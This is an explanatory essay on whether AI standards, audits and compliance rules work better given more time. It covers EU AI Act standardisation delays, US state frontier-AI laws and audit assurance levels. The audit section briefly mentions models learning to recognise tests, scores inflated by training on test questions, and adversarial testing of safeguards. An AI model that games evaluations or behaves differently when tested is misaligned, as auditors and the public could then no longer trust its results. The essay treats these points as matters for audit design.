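# Do standards, audits and compliance rules for AI become more effective with more time?

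## The question, and the parts of a compliance regime

A compliance regime is a set of rules together with the standards, checks and penalties meant to make organisations follow them. Aircraft, medicines and food have had such regimes for decades, and governments are now building them for artificial intelligence. The European Union's AI Act has applied in stages since February 2025, and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. The work is slow because people have to agree on what a developer must do, train auditors to check it, punish companies that fall short, and close loopholes that let companies follow a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. Compliance regimes may therefore work better if the most advanced AI arrives later.

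Siméon Campos and Amber Dawn Ace made a cautious version of this argument in *AGI Timelines in Governance*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 19 December 2022. They compared a world in which artificial general intelligence arrives before 2030 with one in which it arrives later. In a short passage on compliance, they reasoned that writing standards and building an audit system without loopholes takes years, which favours the later world. But they thought China was also more likely to lead in that world, and Western rules might then reach the leading developers only through the Brussels effect, in which EU rules spread abroad because global companies apply them everywhere. They did not think this effect was reliable. On balance they favoured later timelines, "but not very confidently".

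The post gives percentages for most of its claims, but not for this one. It gives an 85% chance that China is more likely to lead after 2030 than before, but only a 35% chance that Chinese developers catch up with Western ones by 2035. If those estimates are right, the main consideration against the argument would probably still not apply in 2035. The 2030 dividing line was seven years away when the post was written and is now just over three years away.

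The claim that compliance becomes more effective with more time is about how well it works if advanced AI comes late, not how likely AI is to come late. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) calls how well a strategy works on a given timeline its "leverage" and treats the probability of that timeline as a second input to any decision. Someone could accept that compliance has more leverage if advanced AI arrives after 2030 and still, given current forecasts, put little weight on that scenario.

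### From law to revision

Take an invented rule: a developer must test a model before releasing it.

A legislature passes that sentence and decides whom it binds. According to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the Illinois law signed in July 2026 applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. Our sentence leaves nearly everything else open, including what to test for, which result would stop the release, and whether it counts as a release when the company's own staff start using the model.

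A standard is an agreed document saying what a product, process or organisation must or should do. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out how a standard becomes formally tied to the law in the EU. The Commission sends a request to the European standards organisations, whose committees of outside experts draft the text. Commission officials attend but do not draft. The Commission then reviews the result and, if it matches the law, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows such a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that it meets the matching legal duty unless they show otherwise. A lax harmonised standard can therefore be worse than none, because it shields the companies that follow it. The EU borrowed this arrangement from its product-safety rules, as *The European approach to regulating AI through technical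 standards* explains, and did not use it in its data-protection law. For now the Commission has requested these standards only for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment or credit scoring. Developers of general-purpose models have a voluntary code of practice, which carries no such presumption.

In their joint drafting rules, the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2021) define a requirement, marked by "shall", as a set of objectively verifiable criteria that anyone claiming conformance must meet without deviation. A recommendation, marked by "should", only suggests a suitable course of action. Neither is binding until a law or a contract refers to the document. If the invented rule said "the developer should consider testing for misuse", an auditor would have nothing to check. If it said "the developer shall run the listed tests on the final version at least 14 days before release, and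 shall record the results", an auditor could read the log and compare the test date with the release date.

Even that second wording would let a company test a model, record an alarming score and release the model on schedule. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration observed in *Role of Standards* (2024) that standards bodies hesitate to settle value questions, such as how much risk is acceptable, and may not be equipped to. It concluded that guidelines do not amount to a compliance regime, and that meeting a standard which only explains how to measure a risk does not show that the risk is acceptable. Legislators or regulators have to set the threshold for acceptable risk.

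ISO/IEC also tell drafters to include only requirements that someone can verify, which may be the tightest constraint on standards for AI. They forbid phrases like "sufficiently strong", and they rule out specifying a product's reliability where no known test can confirm it reasonably quickly. No such test exists for much of what people want from an advanced model, such as good behavior in situations nobody has tried. Luis Aranda, an economist at the OECD, told a 2026 summit that standards describe what good looks like without explaining how to measure it, as White reports in *The interplay between AI standards, regulations*. Committees can therefore finish a standard on time and still have to leave out the requirements that matter.

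The next part is the audit, an independent check of a developer's claims, systems or practices against stated criteria. For our rule, the auditor reads the log, compares the dates and perhaps reruns some tests. Illinois will require a yearly outside audit of its largest frontier developers from January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says California and New York have no equivalent requirement. The auditor in Illinois will check whether the developer followed its own published safety framework. The state's law lists the subjects that the framework must address, but the developer writes it. California's laws of September 2026 regulate who may audit and bar auditors from evaluating their own earlier work, but do not oblige any developer to hire an auditor, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework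 For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

Suppose that, according to the log, the developer ran its tests two days after release. A regulator or prosecutor then has to act. In Illinois only the Attorney General can, and the fine is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $3 million is about 0.6% of a year's sales, and the share is smaller for larger companies. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) puts the EU's maximum fine for practices it bans outright at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

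A developer can keep to the wording of a rule by testing a model in March, retraining it in May and releasing the new version in June under the old name, without new tests. A committee or legislature then has to notice the gap, decide how much change makes a model new, and amend the rule, and auditors need a new procedure to check it. Revision can also loosen a regime. In July 2026 the EU postponed its high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards were late.

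Time plainly matters in the sense that each stage depends on the one before it. Auditors cannot check against a standard that nobody has written, and prosecutors have little to work with until auditors report, so the delays add up.

### Full compliance with little to show for it

A regime can complete the whole chain and still be ineffective, meaning that it does little to reduce harm. Compliance measures only how many organisations formally follow the rules. Surgery in Ontario shows how much compliance and effectiveness can differ.

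Surgical teams use the World Health Organization's 19-item safety checklist at three points in an operation to confirm such things as the patient's identity and the procedure. In a study of eight hospitals, the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when teams adopted it. In July 2010 Ontario began requiring its hospitals to report publicly how often they used the checklist. In *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) found that almost all of 97 large community hospitals reported compliance of 99% or 100% in the first half of 2013, and the lowest figure was 91.6%.

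Deaths barely changed after 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted surgical safety checklists. The researchers compared the three months before adoption with the three months after, covering more than 215,000 procedures. The adjusted risk of death went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. No single hospital had a statistically significant fall in deaths. The journal version, *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), gives an odds ratio for death of 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. These data are consistent with no reduction in deaths or a reduction of up to a fifth, but not with a halving.

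Experts disagree about why it turned out this way, and their explanations lead to opposite predictions about whether more time would have helped. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted that the self-reported 100% was real. In The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* (2014), he argued that regulation works best once a practice of unquestioned value is already the norm. Other critics thought that teams had adopted the list grudgingly, or that three months was too short to see a benefit. If they were right, more years would probably have helped. Urbach and colleagues gave more weight to the possibility that the list added little, since hospitals had long required several of its items, such as marking the surgical site. In that case, another decade of perfect compliance would have made little difference.

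*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) gives a mathematical model of how the same gap could open in AI. A company selling an AI system chooses how easy to make it to audit and, separately, how much to spend on making it less harmful. Buyers insist on a minimum of auditability. The seller supplies exactly that minimum, because anything more costs money and makes a penalty more likely, and then reduces harm only as far as the expected penalty makes worthwhile. In the model, the seller can meet the buyers' requirement without lying while the harm continues.

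### A four-factor model

A rough formula helps to keep the parts of a regime apart:

effectiveness = reach × fit × detection × response

Reach is the share of risky activity that the rule covers. Fit is the share of the risk in that activity that the rule addresses. Detection is the share of violations that somebody finds, and response is the share of detected violations that somebody corrects in time to prevent harm. Multiplying these four shares gives the share of all the harm that the regime prevents.

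The test-before-release rule is limited in reach because it does not cover developers below the size threshold or outside the jurisdiction. It is limited in fit because it misses anything that goes wrong during training or internal use, and every hazard for which no test exists. Campos and Dawn Ace had a demanding idea of fit. Their example of a strong measure was requiring developers to keep their best models cut off from outside networks during training, which a release test would not cover.

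The numbers below are invented, and only the comparisons between rows matter.

| Case | Reach | Fit | Detection | Response | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| Much better detection | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| Every factor 0.1 higher | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| Much better detection, reduced reach | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.11 |

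When all four factors are middling, about nine-tenths of the harm remains. Turning mediocre auditors into excellent ones, which might take a profession decades, raises the total only to 0.19. A small improvement in all four factors does slightly better. With reach at 0.7 and fit at 0.6, the total cannot exceed 0.42, however good the auditing and punishment are. The last row illustrates the worry about China, in which the auditors improve but the leading developers move beyond the regime's reach, and the total returns to where it began.

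Multiplying the factors is misleading in several ways, mostly because they depend on one another. The formula counts only violations that somebody catches, but a good regime works largely by deterrence. A company that expects an auditor to find missing tests will run the tests. In a worked example by Burnat and Davidson, harm occurs with probability 0.6 if the seller does nothing. If the customer cannot easily switch suppliers and there is no independent audit, the seller does enough to lower the probability to 0.37. Easier switching makes the customer's complaints credible and lowers it to 0.27. Adding strong independent audit rights lowers it to zero, and the customer then stops monitoring because there is nothing left to find. Burnat and Davidson chose the parameters for illustration, but the example shows how detection can change the seller's behaviour and how one kind of checking can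 crowd out another. A product of four fixed shares cannot represent either effect.

A rule can also gain in detection but lose in fit, because drafters who may write only verifiable requirements will tend to choose whatever is easy to verify. Enforcement can itself reduce reach. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that risk-based AI rules often displace harm from regulated to unregulated domains and from visible to opaque actors. Where that happens, regulators will see improvement in the areas they oversee while total harm stays level or rises. The formula will miss this because it cannot go below zero. An average figure for reach can also mislead. If a handful of companies account for most of the danger, a reach of 0.7 could mean that the rule covers all of them or that it leaves out the one that matters most.

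### Two kinds of more time

"More time" can mean that institutions get more years to mature, so that committees finish their drafts, auditors gain experience, and courts settle what the rules mean. It can also mean that AI changes more slowly, so that a test written this year is still valid next year. The argument that more time helps because standards are slow to write depends mainly on the number of years. Closing loopholes depends at least as much on how fast AI changes, because people have to close them faster than new ones open.

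More years before advanced AI arrives need not mean that models change more slowly. Advanced AI might arrive in 2045 because research slowed down, and then regulators would get both more time and slower change. Or it might arrive in 2045 because the goal was further off than people thought, while models kept changing every few months. Regulators would then have two decades of practice, but with models that kept changing. Suppose a standard takes three years to write, which is roughly the usual figure for ISO/IEC according to NTIA, and new models make its tests obsolete within one year. Waiting ten years would not help, because the three editions produced in that time would each be out of date when published. If the tests stayed useful for six years, the same committee working at the same speed could keep a current standard in force nearly all the time.

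A compliance regime also doesn't mature just because years pass. Governments can leave the time unused, or postpone duties and put off the preparation until the new deadline is close. They can also help a regime mature sooner. Nine days after signing California's auditor laws, for example, the governor ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year.

### What would count as evidence

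If compliance works better with more time, older regimes should reduce more harm than young ones, and the gain should come from the regime rather than from better technology or richer companies. In AI, we would expect the lag between a new capability and a usable standard to shrink, auditors to catch a growing share of the violations that later come to light anyway, and each loophole to stay open for less time than the one before. Coverage would also have to not shrink as new developers appear.

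Evidence against the claim that standards, audits and compliance rules for AI become more effective with time would include a lag that stays constant or grows, auditors who miss the same kinds of violation after decades of practice, and regulators who lose powers or budget as public attention fades. Strong evidence against it would be the leading developers moving outside the jurisdictions that have rules, or a mature regime in another industry with high compliance and no fall in harm.

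More statutes, more certified companies and higher reported compliance would be weak evidence that AI rules are becoming more effective. Reported compliance was near-perfect in Ontario, yet a before-and-after study found no significant benefit across the province. Simple before-and-after comparisons of harm are also weak evidence, because an earlier study with the same design found that deaths fell by almost half in eight hospitals.

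## How long AI standards take to write

A formal standard usually takes one and a half to three years to write. The first one tied to the EU's AI Act took about 41 months from the European Commission's request to legal effect. Extra years before advanced AI arrives would let committees finish more standards, but it is much less clear that they get faster with practice. In Europe, nobody has yet asked committees to write the standards that would matter most for frontier developers.

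### From proposal to legal citation

A standard starts as a proposal, which national standards bodies accept or reject. If they accept it, a committee of experts drafts and revises the standard until no serious objection remains. BSI, the British standards body, lists the remaining stages as public comment (called the public enquiry in Europe), comment resolution, approval and publication. Approval normally means a formal vote by the national bodies. For a harmonised standard, the European Commission also requests the standard before this process and cites it afterwards.

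The ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, estimates in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that writing a standard often takes 18 to 36 months from proposal to publication. ISO plans for the same range. ANSI's *ISO IEC ITU coordination New work items* (2026), a list of newly proposed projects, puts a standard for the specification sheets of printer ink and toner on a 36-month track.

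Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of frontier AI developers. According to the ITU, he said the ISO/IEC standard on AI risk management had taken four to five years, which he thought was far too long.

### Forty-one months for one standard

CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards organisations, founded a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The European Commission sent them a request for standards, M/593, on 22 May 2023. It now lists ten areas in which it wants standards, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the standards were due in April 2025. After the committee missed that deadline, the Commission revised the request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, which the committee also missed.

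The first deadline was probably never realistic. Legislators were still negotiating the Act when the request went out, and they published the final text only on 12 July 2024. The committee then had less than ten months to match its drafts to the law, while even a quick standard usually takes 18 months.

People close to the work give other reasons for the delay. Commission officials told the committee's November 2025 meeting that the main problem was a shortage of technical expertise. Adam Leon Smith wrote in a Substack post that the committee is large and diverse, which slows agreement, and that some standards were requested in areas with no established state of the art. More time would help with some of these problems more than others. Governments can train and pay more experts, and the EU already funds some. More years of research may provide the missing science. But a large committee with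 conflicting interests could take just as long to agree in 2035 as it did in 2025.

Some of the delay came from writing standards that fitted the law. Europe could have adopted a finished standard in 2023, when ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard for AI. But the European Commission judged it unsuitable for the Act's quality management duty, because its idea of risk and its overall purpose were too different. JTC 21 had also declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO/IEC, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) publishes with members of the committee.

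In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, about a dozen EU officials reviewed every draft. They found problems with how detailed the requirements were, what each standard covered and how the standards fitted together. In April, the European Trade Union Confederation expected the drafts to reach public enquiry one after another over the summer, but the first didn't reach it until the autumn.

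In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC changed their procedures to speed up AI standards. Under their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small drafting group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, they would publish it without a formal vote. They aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. ETUC reported that they had also frozen new AI projects outside the Commission's request, even those they accepted the market needed.

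The first standard completed was EN 18286:2026, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC announced its publication on 31 July 2026, and the Commission cited it in October. If the enquiry on EN 18286 lasted twelve weeks, like the one on ISO/IEC 42001, the time divides roughly as follows.

| Stage of EN 18286 | Ended | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| From the Commission's request to the start of the enquiry | October 2025 | 29 months |
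| Public enquiry | January 2026 | 3 months |
| Comment resolution, approval and publication | July 2026 | 6 months |
| Commission review and citation | October 2026 | 3 months |

About 70% of the time passed before the public could formally comment. Skipping the formal vote can save only part of the six months after the enquiry. Using the small drafting group could save much more because it is meant to shorten the longest stage, but it is also the more controversial of the two changes. CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) reports that several committee members thought the accelerated process would undermine consensus and seriously harm standardisation. The accelerated drafts covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias, where agreement had been hardest to reach.

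A second drawback of skipping the vote is that the standards organisations leave the comments from the enquiry for the next edition. If the Commission then cites the standard, companies that follow it get the presumption of conformity even though the committee has not yet dealt with critics' objections.

The 41-month figure somewhat overstates how slow the committee was. EN 18286 was finished 27 months after the final Act was published, which is ordinary for a formal standard. But it was the first standard in the request to be finished, so all the others have already taken longer.

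It also covers only a small part of what the Act demands. A company that follows EN 18286 gets a presumption of conformity with Article 17, the duty to have a quality management system, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains. An auditor can use the standard to check whether a company has the right procedures and responsibilities in place. The standards for judging whether its system is accurate, robust or secure are not finished. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) set out where they stood in December 2025:

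| Subject | Position in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Committee working through more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the text |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | Enquiry planned for 23 January 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | Enquiry planned for 11 February 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | Draft due that month, enquiry planned by February 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | Full redraft under way after a critical Commission review |
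| Datasets | Working draft still to come, "more contributions needed" |
| Bias | Working draft still to come |

In late October 2026 all of these were still in development, which can mean anything from a rough draft to a text awaiting approval. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, shows that by July the committee had split logging, transparency and human oversight into three separate standards. The committee will miss its third target as well unless most of the set comes out in the next few weeks.

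### The Digital Omnibus on AI

In the autumn of 2025, the Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in less than a year, but no harmonised standard was ready. That November, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that would have tied the duties to the standards. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), once the Commission confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available, companies would have had six months to comply for uses such as recruitment and twelve months for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. If the tools never became available, the duties would still have applied on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

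Business groups disagreed about the link. SME United, which represents small firms, wanted it. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, preferred fixed dates. Two telecoms associations asked for a full year after the standards were in place. The consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay itself.

Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates, using the two that the Commission had proposed as outer limits. They reached a deal on 7 May 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached*. The resulting law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, began to apply on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have started.

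I̶n̶ practice the fixed dates have one clear advantage.

A company whose staff sat on JTC 21 could otherwise have postponed its own duties, up to the outer limit, by slowing down the drafting. But the duties can no longer start early if the standards are ready early. If the standards are late again, companies will have to comply without them, which is legal but expensive. Adam Leon Smith cites radio equipment, where nearly all manufacturers had to plan for costly outside assessment of some cybersecurity duties until the EU harmonised the relevant standards in 2025.

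The postponement also reduces the Act's reach. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the Act covers high-risk systems in service before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Companies therefore have 16 more months to launch systems for uses such as recruitment, and those systems may stay outside the rules. The Commission estimated that moving the dates would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It did no separate impact assessment, so there is no comparable official figure for the harm that earlier duties might have prevented.

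### Faster documents with less legal weight

For general-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers train, the EU used a code of practice instead of waiting for a standard. Independent experts appointed by the Commission started on the code in September 2024 and published it in July 2025. They consulted close to a thousand participants but wrote the text themselves and did not need everyone to agree. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

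The code took ten months to write, about a quarter of the time EN 18286 took, but signatories get no presumption of conformity. It also left some important points vague. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, 15 months after the code, is entirely about how to interpret one commitment, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. It examines the commitment's wording, purpose and related law, then gives companies a detailed checklist. A slower process might have settled some of these questions before the code was published.

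If the Commission requested its first harmonised standards for general-purpose models in January 2027 and the work took 41 months again, the first would take legal effect in June 2030. If it took 27 months, the date would be April 2029. So if advanced AI arrives before 2030, as in the earlier of the two worlds that Campos and Dawn Ace compared, these standards would come very late or not at all, and regulation would have to rely mostly on the code. This is probably the best support in the European record for the view that compliance rules would work better if advanced AI arrived later.

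The Commission can bypass the committees by writing "common specifications" itself under Article 41 of the Act, and companies that follow them also get a presumption of conformity. It told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had no plans to do this, so some of the delay is a choice. It said it wanted technical rules that reflected the state of the art and a consensus of industry and society. It might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

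The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took about 18 months to write its AI Risk Management Framework, from its first request for comments in July 2021 to publication in January 2023. It added a profile for generative AI in July 2024, about nine months after a presidential order called for one. NIST could move quickly because no national bodies had to vote, but companies are free to ignore both documents. Industry groups can be even faster, but the ITU warns that the resulting unofficial frameworks are inconsistent with one another and let companies choose whichever suits them best.

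### Who sits on the committees

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about how the EU makes AI standards. It argued that a few large companies dominate the work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes and working documents, and to make consultants name their clients.

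Outsiders cannot easily check the claim of dominance because the membership list does not give the experts' employers. Even Commission officials with access to the committee's online platform can see only which national body appointed each expert. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission cited a survey that the committee's own inclusiveness group began in March 2025. According to that survey, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

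That figure is not very reassuring, because independents may include consultants with undisclosed clients, which was part of the complaint, and a headcount does not show who does the work. The ITU says Big Tech staff spend up to 80 hours a week in standards meetings, presumably the combined time of a company's whole team, and thinks this gives them disproportionate influence. Few charities could match that time. The EU gives ETUC an average of €366,000 a year for its work on standards of every kind, and the consumer group ANEC €1.37 million.

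Still, large companies do not control all the work. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for quality management, risk management and conformity assessment, and ANEC has experts in every working group. The Commission also argued, reasonably, that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude companies that build AI systems, when the committee was already short of people who understood the technology.

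CEN and CENELEC defended their procedures in a reply attached to the Commission's. Under their rules, only the organisations that cooperate on a standard can see its working documents, but any interested party can comment on the finished draft during the public enquiry. They said they had done more than usual to inform people about the AI work, through a website, a LinkedIn group and the inclusiveness newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers. The Commission added that a draft has no legal effect until it is cited, and that releasing preparatory papers would harm the two organisations' commercial interests.

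European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the request two days later.

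More time may not make the committees more balanced. In the Commission's evaluation, consumer, environmental, union and small-business groups said the length of the process and the cost of taking part were among their main difficulties. A slow process favours those who can afford to keep attending. The fast track has a similar bias, because experts who are already active do the drafting.

### Whether a second edition comes faster

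JTC 21 should find some things easier next time. It already has its members and much of its vocabulary, Commission officials have experience reviewing its drafts, and the law it is working from is in final form. But it will start with a backlog of any comments left over from the enquiries and a catalogue of AI risks, which it put off writing to finish the risk management standard sooner.

The international AI standards show little sign of being revised quickly. ISO and IEC published their standard on AI concepts and terminology in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT made generative AI familiar to the public. In December 2025, ETUC reported that national bodies had approved, with comments, an amendment to cover generative AI. By then three years had passed, which is about as long as a slow first edition takes.

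The European cement standard, EN 197-1, is a worse precedent. According to Adam Leon Smith, its revision has dragged on for over a decade and pushed the industry to look for alternatives. It has taken this long even though cement changes far more slowly than AI and the committee had a complete first edition to work from. This may be an extreme case, but Smith also lists delays to standards for medical devices and machinery. The EU has relied on harmonised standards since 1985 and still does not deliver them on time.

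## What an AI audit can establish

At the start of 2026, even the most thorough outside checks of frontier developers could support only modest conclusions, for example that a few weeks of testing had found no serious problem in one model. Auditors could not show that the company had told them everything. Deeper access and better tools would let them conclude much more. Illinois will require yearly audits starting in 2028. But if models get better at recognising tests, some kinds of finding will be weaker evidence than they are now.

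### From contract to report

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe in detail how outsiders could audit a frontier developer. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the field's growth, but they say openly that current audits can prove little.

Suppose a developer hires auditors to examine its newest model and how it decides what to release. The two sides first sign a contract that sets the scope. Brundage and colleagues want auditing to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as chatbots encouraging self-harm, though a single audit may cover only one of these. Ideally, the auditors also write down their tests and the criteria for passing before they see any results.

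At a minimum, auditors can send the model prompts through its API, the interface that other software uses. They learn more if they also get a version without safety guardrails, which shows what the model could do if the guardrails failed. To judge the company, they need its internal documents, such as incident reports, risk assessments, meeting notes and records of how it used its computing power. Developers worry about leaks, so auditors may have to read the most sensitive ones at the company's offices.

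The auditors then run their own tests. They keep the questions private, and the company agrees not to look at them or train on them, since a model trained on the questions could score well without being safe. The auditors also attack the model's safeguards as hard as a real adversary would. And they have to confirm that customers are using the same model, with the same filters and tools attached, because otherwise the results may not apply to the product customers have.

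Interviews help show whether the company follows its written policies. For example, a policy may let the safety team block a release, while in practice the product team sets the date and the safety team signs off. Auditors can check this by asking several people separately about the last release and comparing their answers with the record of the decision.

The company sees a draft of the report and can correct factual errors. The final report gives the audit's scope, anything the auditors left out and why, their conclusions and reasoning, and how much confidence the conclusions deserve. The board gets the full text, and the public usually gets a redacted one. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a light audit could conclude, for example, that the auditors saw no evidence in three weeks of testing through the API that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A longer audit,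 or one with better access, might have found such evidence.

### A model, a management system or a whole company

Two companies can both advertise that they have passed an independent audit when the auditors looked at completely different things.

An audit of a model tests what that model can do and how it behaves, but doesn't cover the developer's other models. A frontier developer always has others, including research versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The audit also provides little evidence of how the model behaves once the developer builds it into a larger system. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still contribute to harm as part of an agent that works through a long series of steps.

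An audit of a management system examines how a company organises its work. The main international standard for this is ISO/IEC 42001, which the European Commission judged unsuitable for the AI Act. An auditor using it checks that the company has policies, has put named people in charge, assesses risks by a regular procedure and keeps records. But the standard does not limit how dangerous a model may be, so a company could follow its procedure, record that a model was risky, have the right manager accept the risk, and keep its certificate.

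Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should assess the whole company, meaning its models and systems, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. Each can reveal problems in the others. If the hardware records contain a large block of unexplained computing time, the company may have trained a model it did not mention, or may not know what its own staff are doing. A whole-company audit still doesn't cover what customers do with the models, so a hospital using one of those models would need its own checks. This kind of audit is also the hardest to carry out, and auditors will have to work from samples.

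### Four levels of assurance

An assurance level is a grade for how much an audit's conclusion depends on trusting the audited company. Financial auditors already distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, with cost estimates they call very uncertain.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditors must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
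| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Most of what the company tells them about itself |
| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | That the areas they did not sample resemble those they did, and that the company is not actively deceiving them |
| 3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent |
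| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | That nobody has a completely new way to cheat or knows of a hidden flaw in well-studied cryptography |

A level 1 audit can catch dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. A level 2 audit can also catch sloppiness, such as a company publishing only its most flattering test results, because the auditors rerun some of the tests. Only a level 3 audit makes deliberate, well-organised deception hard to hide.

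In January 2026, no audit had gone beyond level 1. Most outside assessments used only public information and products. Developers who gave more access did so under one-off, confidential contracts, and they could influence the timing, the scope and what the assessors published. A level 2 audit requires a company to open its confidential records to outsiders for months, and few will do that without agreed ways to protect trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues thought these protections could be ready by mid-2026 with investment. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

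Levels 3 and 4 depend on unfinished technology. To rule out a hidden training run, auditors would have to match all of a company's computing to known activities, which is technically difficult. Level 4 would also need logs that nobody can alter unnoticed and chips that can provide proof of what they have run. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, have tried software that lets outsiders evaluate a model without either side revealing confidential information, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

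The paper's best guesses were early 2027 for level 3 and late 2027 for level 4, but only if large investments began soon. So more time would help here mainly if someone funds the research, and without that funding level 3 could be about as far away in 2030 as it was in 2026.

### One claim at each level

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. If a developer claims only that "our model weights are secured", auditors cannot check the claim, because the developer has not specified whom the weights are secured against. Auditors could check a more specific claim, for example that no single employee can copy the weights out of the company's data centres and that the security team would notice an attempt within an hour. Brundage and colleagues' lists of methods show roughly what auditors could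 say about this claim, though they do not work through it themselves.

At level 1, the auditors would have a written statement, an overview of the safeguards, an organisation chart and a few interviews. Testing a model through its API reveals nothing about where the company stores the weights. The auditors could report only that the company has a policy and that nothing they saw contradicts it.

At level 2, the auditors could check some of the controls themselves. They might read the records of past security incidents, watch a staged attempt to copy the weights, and inspect 40 of 600 staff accounts to see whether each has only the permissions it should. This would probably expose a widespread failure. But if ten of the 600 accounts had excessive permissions, a random sample of 40 would miss all ten about half the time. The auditors would also be assuming that copies of the weights they hadn't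 checked, such as one in a customer's data centre, are equally well protected.

At level 3, the audit covers every copy, including old research versions. The auditors verify all the important security measures directly and stay for years, so they see changes as the company makes them. They could conclude that the controls cover all the copies they know of and have stayed in place since the last report. They would still rely on their monitoring equipment and on nobody having tampered with the chips before delivery.

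Level 4 would add tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections, several audit teams that share no tools or suppliers, and rewards for staff who report a theft. The auditors' conclusion should then hold even if a rich and determined company tried to mislead them. That conclusion would still be about the company's controls, and no level of audit can prove that a thief will never get past them.

An audit required by law may test a weaker claim than this one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer's safety framework to describe how it protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. The auditor only checks whether the company follows its own framework, so a company that promised only passwords and a locked door would pass if it had them.

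### How long a finding lasts

Parts of an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, according to Brundage and colleagues. Even without training a new model, the company might connect the existing one to the web, loosen a filter that blocked too many harmless questions, or send some users to a cheaper version at busy times. Any of these can change what the system will do after the audit report is written.

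Suppose a finding about a model's behaviour stays reliable for three weeks. With one audit a year, the public would have a current finding about 6% of the time. Ya Libnan's *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), which reposts an Axios story, reports that a Massachusetts Senate bill would require independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months. That would raise the figure to about 17%. Testing more often helps, but no realistic schedule of separate audits would keep up with a product that changes every few weeks.

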